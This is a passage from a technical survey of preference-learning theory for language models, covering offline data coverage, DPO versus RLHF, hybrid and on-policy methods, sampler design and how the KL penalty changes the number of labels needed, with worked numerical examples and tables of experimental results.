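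RL-LOW's expected loss in reward is at most $\exp(-\Omega(n/H))$, where $H$ is a measure of difficulty that depends on the reward gaps, and no algorithm can improve the exponent by more than a constant factor. The rate is exponential because RL-LOW loses nothing as long as it ranks the best response first, however inaccurate its estimates are, and the chance of a wrong order falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. In the example with probability 0.001 and an advantage of 1, by a standard concentration inequality, 43 direct comparisons bring the chance of a wrong order below 1%. Collecting them takes about 22,000 labels, compared with the 255,000 needed to estimate the advantage to within 0.1. With an advantage of only 0.1, the same calculation gives about 1.8 million labels.

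These results are consistent with the lower bound of Zhu and colleagues, whose proof picks a new problem for each $n$, with a reward gap that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. They are also consistent with the failure of the greedy policy, where the decisive pair makes up $1/n$ of the data, so the number of comparisons of that pair does not grow with $n$. Chen and Tan hold every pair's share fixed, so each pair in the data eventually gets as many labels as it needs. RL-LOW can therefore do without pessimism, but with thousands of rare responses, collecting enough labels for each pair may take more than a finite budget allows.

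### When offline data suffice, and what can be checked

Offline data are enough if the reward or policy class contains the right candidate, rewards are bounded, and $n$ is large relative to $\kappa^2 C^{\pi^*}/\varepsilon^2$ times the complexity of the class. In addition, either the learner must be pessimistic or the data must cover every policy it could choose.

A practitioner can check part of this without new labels. Given fixed features, Chen and Tan's condition on feature differences is a matrix rank computation, and $\Lambda(\pi)$ is easy to compute for any policy that already exists. The coefficient $C^\pi$ of a trained policy can be estimated by sampling its responses and averaging their probability ratios, which can be computed from the language models' output probabilities. But this estimate is unreliable when rare responses have very large ratios. If the trained policy gives a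 certain response one time in a thousand, and the reference policy one time in a billion, this response alone contributes 1,000 to $C^\pi$, yet a sample of 100 responses misses it 90% of the time. It is therefore easier to show that coverage is bad than that it is good.

The coefficient in the theorems is defined for the optimal policy, which the learner is trying to find. If the best response never appears in the data, no one can tell from the data that it is missing, and a good score for the trained policy shows only that training stayed within what the data covers. Nor can anyone verify that the reward class contains the true reward function. Without this knowledge, pessimism offers the weaker guarantee of Zhan and colleagues, that the trained policy is no worse than the policy that generated the data. To find out whether it is better, a team can sample responses from the trained policy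 and ask people to compare them with the reference policy's, which requires new labels.

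## New responses without new labels

Standard RLHF and DPO can start from the same $n$ preference comparisons, but only RLHF then samples new responses, which it scores with a fixed reward model. In theory the two methods solve the same problem, yet RLHF has repeatedly outperformed DPO in academic, industrial and open-source evaluations.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, attribute the lead to the KL penalty, which DPO enforces only on responses in its data. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, instead attribute it to the reward model, which they think is easier to learn than a policy.

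### Why DPO needs global coverage

Song and colleagues give a counterexample with one prompt and three responses. Suppose the reference policy produces $y_1$ and $y_2$ with probability 0.5 each and never produces $y_3$, and that $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equally good. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of $\pi(y_1)$ to $\pi(y_2)$, so a policy with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 fits the comparisons as well as the reference policy, which is optimal here. At $\beta = 0.1$, its implicit reward is off by only 0.01 on $y_1$ and $y_2$. But it sometimes produces $y_3$, which the reference policy never does, so its KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite and $J_\beta = -\infty$.

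Song and colleagues prove that such a policy exists whenever all-policy coverage fails, however accurate the implicit reward is on average over the reference policy's responses. The same is true of IPO. Conversely, if the implicit reward has root mean squared error $s$ on those responses, the gap in $J_\beta$ is at most of order $C_{\text{all}}\,s$. At the usual rate for maximum likelihood, order $C_{\text{all}}^2\kappa^2\log|\mathcal R|/\varepsilon^2$ labels suffice for a gap of $\varepsilon$, where $\mathcal R$ is the class of rewards.

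The negative result shows that a bad policy can have a low loss, but not that training finds it. Also, a softmax language model never assigns a probability of exactly zero. If $y_3$ had reference probability $10^{-9}$ instead, the same policy would have a KL divergence of about 1.7, which would lower $J_\beta$ by 0.17, plus any shortfall in $y_3$'s reward. The positive result assumes a policy class rich enough to fit the reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a case with a limited class in which DPO lowers the expected reward below that of the starting policy, even with unlimited Bradley-Terry data and exact optimization. The outcome depends on how often each pair appears, so global coverage alone is not sufficient.

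Moving probability to unseen responses can also improve a policy. In another example from Song and colleagues, three responses have features $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$, the reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and the data compare only the first two. Suppose labellers prefer the second response to the first by a reward difference of 1. If rewards are linear in the features, the third response must have a reward 1 higher than the second, and at $\beta=1$ DPO correctly changes the probabilities to 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. As in the earlier DPO example, the preferred response in the data loses probability along with the rejected one, but here the policy improves.

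### Coverage near the reference policy

RLHF can manage with less because its policy stays within a known distance of the reference. Suppose the estimated reward has range $R_{\max}$, as clipping or normalization ensures in practice. The reference policy pays no KL penalty, so a policy that beats it on the training objective cannot pay more in penalty than it gains in estimated reward. Its KL divergence is therefore at most $R_{\max}/\beta$, and the data only have to cover policies within that distance:

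$$C_{\text{loc}} = \max_{\pi:\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\le R_{\max}/\beta}\ \max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Song and colleagues prove the same bound for RLHF as for DPO, with $C_{\text{loc}}$ in place of $C_{\text{all}}$. In the counterexample, every policy that can produce $y_3$ has infinite KL divergence from the reference policy, so $C_{\text{loc}}$ is at most 2 while $C_{\text{all}}$ is infinite.

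The separation is much weaker when $y_3$ is very rare. With a reference probability of $10^{-9}$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the permitted distance is 4. A policy that answers $y_3$ about 22% of the time is within that distance, and its probability ratio on $y_3$ exceeds 200 million, compared with a $C_{\text{all}}$ of one billion. Song and colleagues are aware of this and assume that $C_{\text{loc}}$ is reasonably small.

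The closed form of the optimal policy gives a better estimate in this case. The proof evaluates the reward error only on the true optimum and on the policy that RLHF returns. With exact optimization, both have ratios of at most $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, or 55 here. DPO's policy has the same form, but nothing limits its implicit reward on responses outside the data. RLHF's advantage therefore depends on the bounded reward, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail on the same counterexample if the estimated reward of $y_3$ could grow without limit. They also conjecture that single-policy coverage would not be enough for RLHF with a KL penalty.

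### Why the penalty needs samples from the current policy

The KL penalty averages log ratios over the trained policy's own responses, some of which may be missing from an offline dataset. For example, the earlier policy with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 might have a reference that gives $y_3$ a probability of $10^{-9}$. An offline dataset of any realistic size then contains only $y_1$ and $y_2$, each with a log ratio of −0.105. Reweighting these responses to match $\pi$ gives an estimate of −0.09, although a KL divergence is never negative. The true value is 1.7, and its only positive term comes from $y_3$. Thirty samples from $\pi$ include $y_3$ with probability 96%, and each occurrence contributes a log ratio of 18.4.

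The divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, averages over the reference policy's responses, so offline data are enough to estimate it. Several researchers have proposed adding it to DPO, but it is only about 0.1 for this policy, so adding it would hardly discourage the policy. Estimating $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ requires samples from the current policy, because each update changes $\pi$. These samples need no labels or reward model, since the log ratio uses only the probabilities the two language models assign.

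Song and colleagues built a method around this observation, called hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). Each training step does the following:

1. Draw a batch of offline comparisons and compute the DPO loss.
2. Sample new responses from the current policy to prompts in the dataset.
3. Use the log ratios of those responses to estimate the gradient of the KL divergence.
4. Update the policy on the DPO loss plus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence.

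A version with a hard limit on the KL divergence has the same guarantee as RLHF under local coverage. The main experiment used Pythia models trained on TL;DR, a dataset of forum posts with about 93,000 training comparisons between summaries. GPT-4 judged the results on 600 posts.

| Model | Method | Win rate (standard deviation) | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% (2.5) | 44.9 |
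| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% (2.4) | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% (0.4) | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% (1.9) | 49.0 |

The fall in KL divergence is far larger than the variation across the three random seeds. The gain in win rate is less certain, especially for the smaller model. HyPO took four to five hours to train, while DPO took one to two.

For general chat, Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. However, HyPO also penalized response length in this experiment, so the KL term may not account for all of the improvement. On summarization, HyPO still did worse than published results for PPO. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that their theory may not explain the whole benefit of RLHF, and suggest that a learned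 reward may generalize better.

### The information argument

Swamy and colleagues start from the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that processing data cannot add information about its source. Fitting a reward model and scoring new responses with it both process the labels, so these steps can lose information from the labels but cannot add any. The reward model already determines the optimal policy, so sampling is unnecessary in principle but is a practical way to compute that policy.

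They also prove that RLHF and direct maximum likelihood return the same policy if optimization is exact and the reward class contains exactly the rewards that the policy class can express through log probabilities. With a reference policy, the corresponding result for DPO also requires that the best policy lie in the class. Neither result depends on coverage or on the number of labels. This does not contradict Song and colleagues, who bound the reward model's values but leave DPO's implicit reward unbounded, because the equivalence assumes that both methods use the same class of rewards.

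Swamy and colleagues tested whether a gap remains in practice by using DPO as the optimizer for both the online and offline methods. They trained a reward model from the same checkpoint and on the same TL;DR comparisons as the offline DPO policy. Then they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst of each 25. They call this online DPO, though it uses no new human labels. It clearly beat offline DPO with the same hyperparameters and number of gradient steps. Running a round of online DPO on the finished DPO policy improved it further.

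Several of their other experiments count against rival explanations. Both methods used DPO's regularization without HyPO's extra KL term, so the missing KL control cannot explain the gap between them. Nearly tripling the training set by adding prompts barely changed the win rate, though more redundant samples should have helped if they merely made optimization easier. The second round of training still helped when all the comparisons came from one policy, so a broader mix of training data was not essential.

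### Is judging easier to learn than generating?

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a function that scores responses well can be simpler than one that generates good responses. In their maze example, a reward model only has to recognize paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy has to pick the right direction in every cell. If training finds simple functions from fewer examples, a reward model needs fewer labels than a policy. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches among all policies. A further theorem shows that, under realizability, RLHF would equal maximum likelihood restricted to that smaller set.

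Some of the evidence fits this view well. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy. Ordinary reward models also predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards did.

Swamy and colleagues then tried to make the gap disappear. For two-word summaries, where generating should be about as easy as judging, online DPO improved the win rate by about one point at most. In another test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary. A judge would have to store that summary for each post, and anyone who had it could copy it. Online DPO gave no improvement in this test.

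Neither test isolates the complexity of judging. When summaries are two words long, the best and worst of 25 samples can differ only a little. A reward model that never sees the reference summary may simply be inaccurate on ROUGE-L, in which case any theory would predict no gain.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute the explanation more directly. They prove that an implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the policy's probability of a correct answer grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. For $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000, which would raise a probability of $10^{-12}$ to only about $2\times10^{-8}$.

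Implicit reward models are usually less accurate than ordinary ones, and one experiment tested whether the difficulty of generation explains this. It used Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter model trained as an implicit reward model identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model. The implicit reward model did not generate a single correct route. So a policy can learn to judge responses without learning to generate them, and the difficulty of generation does not explain the usual gap in accuracy.

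Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two kinds of model generalize. An ordinary reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole response, which can be similar for two paraphrases. An implicit reward adds up the log ratios of particular tokens, so raising it for one wording may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. In their experiments with six language models, implicit rewards were less robust than ordinary reward models to paraphrase and translation, but did as well or better when the test data shifted to mathematics or code.

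### Which part of the advantage is statistical

Generating new responses without labelling them can help, but it adds no new information. Labelling new responses can remove the worst-case dependence on coverage, but generating them alone does not, because the lower bound for offline methods in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* still applies when all the comparisons come from the base policy.

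RLHF and DPO can still need different numbers of labels to reach the same error. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) suggests that RLHF's error depends on the dimension of the reward model and DPO's on that of the policy. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) construct a task in which only $k$ of $d$ reward features matter. DPO's estimation error for the reward is at least of order $d/n$, because its parameterization hides the sparsity. A reward model restricted to $k$ features achieves order $k\log d/n$, up to logarithmic factors. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $k=10$, the ratio between the two rates is about 49. Both methods use the same labels, and the reward model's advantage comes from knowing that the reward is sparse and using an estimator that exploits this.

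Another part of the difference comes from what the reward and policy classes can represent, and more labels would not remove it. Assuming unlimited data and exact optimization, Shi and colleagues find that RLHF is at least as good as DPO, and sometimes strictly better, when the reward class contains the true reward but the policy class lacks the optimal policy. The order reverses when only the reward class is inadequate, because DPO can recover the optimal policy while RLHF optimizes a wrong reward. A team with a small reward model and a large policy could therefore get a worse policy by switching from DPO to RLHF.

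HyPO's gain is best counted as optimization, because the fresh samples let training enforce a penalty that DPO's derivation assumes. The gap that Swamy and colleagues measured looks more like a statistical effect of the model class, whether the reason is simpler judges or less reliance on exact wording. The gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points of win rate as they varied how much of the preference data they trained on. Under their explanation, it should vanish with unlimited labels, but the dataset was apparently too small for it to shrink noticeably.

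## Labelling responses from the current model

Responses from the current policy are convenient to label because training already samples them. It is less clear why a label on one of these responses should be more useful than a label on a response from the reference policy.

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues explain the advantage by tracking how coverage changes during training. Offline theory can treat the coverage coefficient as a constant because the data never change. In online training, each update changes the distribution that generates the next batch. If the update moves the policy toward the optimum, the next batch covers the optimal policy better, and the next estimate is more accurate.

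### Iterative DPO with linear features

The algorithm is the simplest form of iterative DPO. It starts from $\hat\pi_0 = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and runs for $K$ rounds, using $nK$ labels in total. Each round labels $n$ pairs of responses from the current policy $\hat\pi_k$ and minimizes the DPO loss on only those pairs to get $\hat\pi_{k+1}$. The log ratios in the loss always use the original reference policy. If each round used the previous policy instead, every update would multiply the probabilities by another factor of $\exp(r^*/\beta)$. After $K$ rounds the policy would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(Kr^*/\beta)$, which concentrates on the single best response as $K$ grows.

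The theorem covers linear softmax policies,

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle\big), \qquad \|\theta\|\le B,$$

with feature vectors of length at most 1. The reference policy has $\theta = 0$. By the closed form of the KL-regularized optimum, the optimal parameter $\theta^*$ is the vector of reward weights divided by $\beta$, so a weaker KL penalty requires a larger radius $B$.

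Let $V(\pi)$ be the covariance matrix of the features $\phi(x,y)$ for responses from $\pi$, averaged over prompts. A policy $\pi$ covers the optimal policy $\pi^*$ with coefficient $c$ if, in every direction of feature space, the variance under $\pi^*$ is at most $c$ times the variance under $\pi$. The local coverage coefficient $C(r)$ is the smallest $c$ for which every policy with parameters within distance $r$ of $\theta^*$ covers $\pi^*$ with coefficient $c$. It equals 1 at $r=0$ and is at most $e^{2r}$. The reference policy, which generates the first batch, has parameters within $B$ of $\theta^*$, so it covers $\pi^*$ with coefficient at most $C = C(B)$.

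### A lower bound for offline data

Kim and colleagues first prove a worst-case lower bound on the error of any offline method. They construct problems with one prompt and $d$ responses, where each response has its own feature. The optimal policy is close to uniform, but the reference policy gives almost all its probability to one response. When $n$ is large enough that $C/n < 1/d^2$, every method that learns from $n$ pairs drawn from this reference policy has an expected KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)$ of at least order $C/n$ on at least one of the problems.

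The reason is the same scarcity as in the earlier example, where the best response had probability 0.001. Each rare response has a probability of about $1/C$, so $n$ labels include only about $2n/C$ comparisons with it, and the squared error of its estimated reward falls like $C/n$. Earlier lower bounds, including one by Xie and colleagues, showed that a learner starting from the reference policy needs roughly $C$ samples to find a good response at all. The new bound covers learning after that point and shows that poor coverage increases the number of labels offline learning needs at every level of accuracy.

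### One round of labels

Suppose the current parameter is within $r_k$ of $\theta^*$. After a round with $n$ labels, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the next parameter is within $r_{k+1}$, where

$$r_{k+1}^2 = \frac{52\,e^{4\beta B}\,d}{\lambda\,\beta^2\,n}\;C(r_k)\,\log\frac{9\beta B n}{\delta},$$

as long as this gives an $r_{k+1}$ no larger than $B$ or $1/(2\beta)$. Here $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $V(\pi^*)$, the variance of the optimal policy's features in the direction where they vary least.

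The proof uses the error in the fitted preference probabilities to bound the error in the parameters. DPO fits these probabilities with a mean squared error of order $d/n$, up to logarithms, on pairs from $\hat\pi_k$. Inverting the logistic function converts this into a mean squared error in reward differences, which can be larger by a factor of $\kappa^2 \approx e^{4\beta B}$. For two independent responses from $\hat\pi_k$, this error equals $2\beta^2\,\Delta^\top V(\hat\pi_k)\,\Delta$, with $\Delta = \hat\theta_{k+1}-\theta^*$. Replacing $V(\hat\pi_k)$ with $V(\pi^*)$ increases it by at most a factor of $C(r_k)$, and dividing by $\lambda$ then bounds the squared distance between $\hat\theta_{k+1}$ and $\theta^*$.

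### How the rounds build on each other

Every factor except coverage stays the same from round to round. If $\xi$ stands for their product, the bound becomes a recursion that starts at $r_0 = B$:

$$r_{k+1} = \sqrt{\xi\,C(r_k)}.$$

A smaller radius gives a smaller $C(r_k)$, which gives a still smaller radius. For example, take $B = 5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, and suppose coverage worsens exponentially with distance, from $C(0)=1$ to $C(5)=10{,}000$. The table shows the recursion for a batch size that makes $\xi = 0.000625$.

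| Round | Radius before | Coverage coefficient | Radius after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10,000 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 1.06 | 0.026 |

The first round only halves the radius, but that improves the coverage coefficient by a factor of 100. By the fourth round, the data are almost as good as if the optimal policy had generated them, and the radius settles near $\sqrt\xi = 0.025$. Reaching a radius of 0.031 takes three batches here. By the same bound, reaching it in one round with responses from the reference policy would take about 6,300 batches' worth of labels.

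The recursion can also stall. With a quarter as many labels per batch, $\xi$ is about 0.0025, and the first step gives $\sqrt{0.0025\times 10{,}000} = 5$, the same as the starting value. The policy might still improve in practice, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

For the general result, Kim and colleagues assume that $\sqrt{C(r)}$ is convex, or replace $C(r)$ with an upper bound that has this property, such as $e^{2r}$. For any chosen decay factor $\eta$ between 0 and 1, and a batch size above a threshold proportional to $C/\eta^2$, the final policy satisfies

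$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi_K\|\pi^*) \le \|\hat\theta_K-\theta^*\|^2 \le \max\big(e^2\xi/\eta^2,\; B^2\eta^{2K}\big)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The second term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The first depends on the batch size but does not contain $C$.

### The number of labels

To compare totals, the paper assumes that $\beta$ is about $1/B$, which keeps the reward range bounded, and that $d$ is at most polynomial in $B$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the parameter error $\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|$. Up to constants and logarithms,

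$$n_{\text{offline}} \ge \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \le \max\left(\frac{B^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{B}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The term $C\log(B/\varepsilon)$ comes from about $\log(B/\varepsilon)$ batches, each large enough to overcome the initial coverage. The term $B^2/\varepsilon^2$ is the number of labels ordinarily needed to reach the required precision. Labels provide information about reward weights, which are $\beta$ times the parameter, so a parameter error of $\varepsilon$ requires a reward error of about $\varepsilon/B$. The factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ remains but no longer multiplies $C$. Kim and colleagues describe the improvement as exponential, which is true of the factor that multiplies $C$ but not of the total number of labels.

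With $C = 10{,}000$, $B = 5$ and all constants ignored, the two bounds are as follows.

| Parameter error $\varepsilon$ | Offline lower bound | On-policy upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 39,000 |
| 0.01 | 100,000,000 | 250,000 |

At $\beta = 0.2$, a parameter error of 0.1 means a KL divergence of at most 0.01 and a gap of at most 0.002 in $J_\beta$. The bounds show no saving at $\varepsilon = 1$, but the saving approaches a factor of $C/B^2 = 400$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. These values of $C$ and $B$ are only illustrative. In the lower bound's construction, with distances measured by the sum of absolute differences, $C$ is about $e^B$. There, $C = 10{,}000$ corresponds to $B \approx 9.2$, and the on-policy figure at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would be about 45,000.

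### What the comparison leaves out

The first batch comes entirely from the reference policy, so it still has to contain more than about $C$ labels. Since $C$ can grow exponentially with $B$, and therefore with $1/\beta$, this may be far more than a team can collect. On-policy sampling doesn't find the rare responses any sooner, so passive exploration can fail when $\beta$ is small.

The comparison also leaves out the factors $d$, $1/\lambda$ and $e^{4\beta B}$. The features have length at most 1, so their variance over all $d$ directions sums to at most 1, and $\lambda$ cannot exceed $1/d$. The factor $d/\lambda$ in the one-step bound is therefore at least $d^2$, or about 17 million for $d = 4{,}096$. Offline learning has dimension factors too, but even with $\lambda$ near $1/d$, the on-policy upper bound has one more factor of $d$ than the offline lower bounds. A saving of at most a factor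 of 400 cannot offset this extra factor of 4,096. So with these values of $C$ and $B$, the theorem does not prove that on-policy collection needs fewer labels for a model with 4,096 features. It proves a separation only when $C$ is much larger than $d$ and $B^2$, as in the constructed problems with large $B$.

The curvature factor $e^{4\beta B}$ is about 55 when $\beta B = 1$. If rewards can have a larger range, it grows quickly, and the on-policy bound is better than the offline one only for $\beta$ below $1/4$ and sufficiently small $\varepsilon$. The dependence on $C$ and $\lambda$, however, comes from the choice of sampler, and Kim and colleagues remove it by mixing in pairs from a precomputed experimental design.

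### Large batches at the start and the end

Under the one-step bound, reducing the radius by a fixed fraction requires a batch proportional to $C(r_k)/r_k^2$. In the numerical example, this ratio is 400 at a radius of 5, 16 at 2.5 and about 6 at 1.25, then rises to 18 at 0.31 and 120 at 0.1. Early batches have to be large because coverage is bad, and late ones because the remaining error is small and hard to measure. Batches in between need far fewer labels.

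When $C(r)$ grows faster than $r^2$ by at least some fixed power, Kim and colleagues prove that geometrically shrinking batches followed by one large final batch are enough. The number of rounds is of order $\log B$, whatever the target error, and the total number of labels is of order $C + B^2/\varepsilon^2$. For $C = 10{,}000$, $B=5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 12,500 labels, ignoring constants, compared with 39,000 for equal batches. A team would not know $C or how far its model currently is from the optimum, so the result suggests how to divide the labelling budget across rounds but does not give exact batch sizes. The summarization experiment below labels a pair for every prompt in every round, so it does not test this schedule.

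Sun et al. (2026), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, also divide training into stages, but by the kind of data that helps most. They propose that DPO benefits from diverse data early on and from high-quality data later, and they tested this on five models. The proposal fits the coverage argument, since early data from a narrow policy may omit the responses that matter.

### Experiments with language models

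Kim and colleagues first tested on-policy DPO on TL;DR summarization with Pythia 1.4B. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote two summaries per post, and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model chose the better one. The baseline trained for five epochs on the pairs from the first round. GPT-5-mini judged the summaries against those of the starting model, and the results are averages over five runs. On-policy DPO improved substantially on both win rate and reward score, while the baseline levelled off early and got worse after its first epoch. But the on-policy model received new labels in every round, about five times as many in total as the baseline. The experiment shows that new labels are more useful than repeated passes over old ones, but it does not show that an on-policy label is more useful than an off-policy one.

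In the general chat experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained on UltraFeedback prompts, with the reward model ArmoRM in place of human labellers. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the model scored 32.0% before this training. The second method, preference distillation, replaces each binary label with the preference probability that the reward model implies.

| Method | Off-policy, 3 epochs | On-policy, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
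|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3% | 39.8% | 43.2% | 45.4% |
| Preference distillation | 36.5% | 37.9% | 41.4% | 44.0% |

On-policy DPO was behind the off-policy run after one round and overtook it only with the second batch of labels. This advantage did not extend to every benchmark. The two models' final scores were nearly identical on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the off-policy model scored higher on TruthfulQA, 57.2% to 55.5%.

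Distillation also has a better rate in theory. Fitting reward differences directly avoids the randomness of binary labels, so the error falls like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, down to a floor that depends on the accuracy of the reward model. The faster rate requires a model to do the labelling, because a person who picks one of two responses does not report a reward difference.

Another comparison tested the choice of reference policy. REBEL, an existing distillation method, uses the previous policy as its reference in each round. Its win rate peaked at 43.8% in round three and fell to 42.9% by round five. A corrected version, which subtracts part of the reward that the policy has already absorbed, kept improving and reached 44.1%. This is consistent with the prediction that a moving reference makes the policy too extreme, but the differences are about one percentage point, and the table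 doesn't show variation between runs.

### Samplers and the speed of optimization

The coverage theorem assumes that each round minimizes the DPO loss exactly. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, instead study how many gradient steps DPO needs and how that number depends on which pairs the learner samples. They give every response its own parameter, take rewards in $[0,1]$, and assume exact gradients, as if each step used unlimited labels. They measure error as the largest gap, for any pair of responses, between the true reward difference and the difference in DPO's implicit rewards.

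If both responses come from a uniform distribution, the error after $T$ steps is at most $0.588^T$. With a sampler that depends on the current policy, it is at most $0.611^{2^T-1}$. After five steps, these bounds are 0.07 and about $2\times10^{-7}$. Shi and colleagues give an example with three responses where uniform sampling cannot converge faster than exponentially, so a tighter proof could not give uniform sampling the faster rate in general.

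The slope of the logistic function explains this. The gradient depends on errors in preference probabilities, which are roughly errors in reward differences times this slope. The slope is smaller for pairs in which one response is strongly preferred, so under uniform sampling these pairs contribute less to the correction, and no single step size suits every pair. The faster sampler draws some pairs uniformly and builds others from one response with a high implicit reward and one with a low implicit reward. In the right proportions, the frequency of each pair is inversely proportional to its estimated slope. The frequency and the slope then cancel, so one step size removes the error to first order, and the remaining error is on the order of the previous error squared.

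In practice, gradients are noisy because the labels are noisy. With noise of size $s$ (below $1/576$), the policy-dependent sampler, with an added step that rejects some of the most lopsided pairs, reaches an error of at most $14s$ in about $\log(1/s)$ steps. Halving $s$ takes about four times as many labels per step, so the faster convergence does not remove the $1/\varepsilon^2$ factor in the number of labels needed for error $\varepsilon$. Kim and colleagues also object that giving every response its own parameters is unrealistic when there are so many possible texts.

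For language models, Shi and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with the current policy. They draw some pairs directly from it and others from two mixtures of the current and reference policies, which they compute by combining the models' next-token scores. The table gives win rates against the reference model on test prompts after three rounds, with standard deviations over three seeds.

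| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference policy | 73.3% (0.5) | 79.0% (0.9) |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3% (0.2) | 83.5% (0.9) |
| One from each | 78.7% (0.2) | 82.1% (1.3) |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% (0.8) | 84.4% (1.7) |

Each method generated and labelled pairs in every round, which makes this a fairer test of on-policy labels than a comparison against a baseline that reuses its first batch. Sampling from the current policy instead of the reference policy raised scores by about five points on both datasets. The mixed sampler added another 2.4 points on Safe-RLHF, but its advantage of 0.9 on Iterative-Prompt is well within its standard deviation of 1.7. The same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the results, so the experiment could not detect a policy that had learned to exploit that model's errors.

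### When the target moves

Coverage improves from round to round only because every round has the same target. Under the Bradley-Terry model, DPO with unlimited data has the same solution whichever responses the learner samples, as long as every response has some chance of appearing. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that under general preferences the solution can depend on which responses are sampled, and repeated rounds can then fail to converge. Most of the paper's analysis concerns IPO, the variant of DPO with squared loss, which rewards a response for its chance of beating the sampled responses.

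A policy trained only on its own samples can oscillate when three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 0.8. Whenever the policy favours one response, the response that beats it becomes more attractive in the next round. If the original reference policy is used in every round, the process converges for $\beta$ above about 0.26 but keeps oscillating around the uniform policy for $\beta$ below about 0.17. If the previous policy serves as the reference, the uniform policy is unstable at every $\beta$. Drawing some of the samples from a fixed source makes oscillation less likely, as long as the reference does not follow the policy completely.

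Chen and colleagues found the same behaviour in simulations with preference probabilities from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses. Oscillations in the 118 cyclic cases grew stronger as the reference followed the policy more closely or $\beta$ fell. In the 4,924 cases with a consistent ranking, the same changes pushed the policy toward a single response. The number of cycles is weak evidence of how common they are in real preferences, because the simulation chose a rating criterion at random for each pair, which can itself create cycles.

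## How the KL penalty changes the number of labels needed

Halving the error in plain reward takes about four times as many labels, but for the KL-regularized value $J_\beta$, halving an error that is already small takes only twice as many. Early analyses of the regularized problem did not show this because they bounded the gap in $J_\beta$ by the average absolute error of the estimated reward, which gives the same $1/\varepsilon^2$ scaling as for plain reward.

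### Small reward errors cost little

Take one prompt with finitely many responses, and let $\Delta(y) = \hat r(y) - r^*(y)$ be the error of the estimated reward. For $s$ between 0 and 1, let $\pi_s$ be the KL-regularized optimum for the reward $r^* + s\Delta$. Then $\pi_0$ is the true optimum $\pi^*_\beta$ and $\pi_1$ is the learner's policy $\hat\pi$. The gap of $\pi_s$ equals $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*_\beta$, and the closed form of the two policies turns this into

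$$G(s) = s\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[\Delta] - \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\beta}\big[e^{s\Delta/\beta}\big].$$

In the derivative, two terms equal to $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[\Delta]$ cancel, which leaves $G'(s) = \frac{s}{\beta}\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_s}(\Delta)$. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives

$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) = \frac1\beta\int_0^1 s\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_s}(\Delta)\,ds \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\beta}\max_{0\le s\le 1}\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_s}(\Delta).$$

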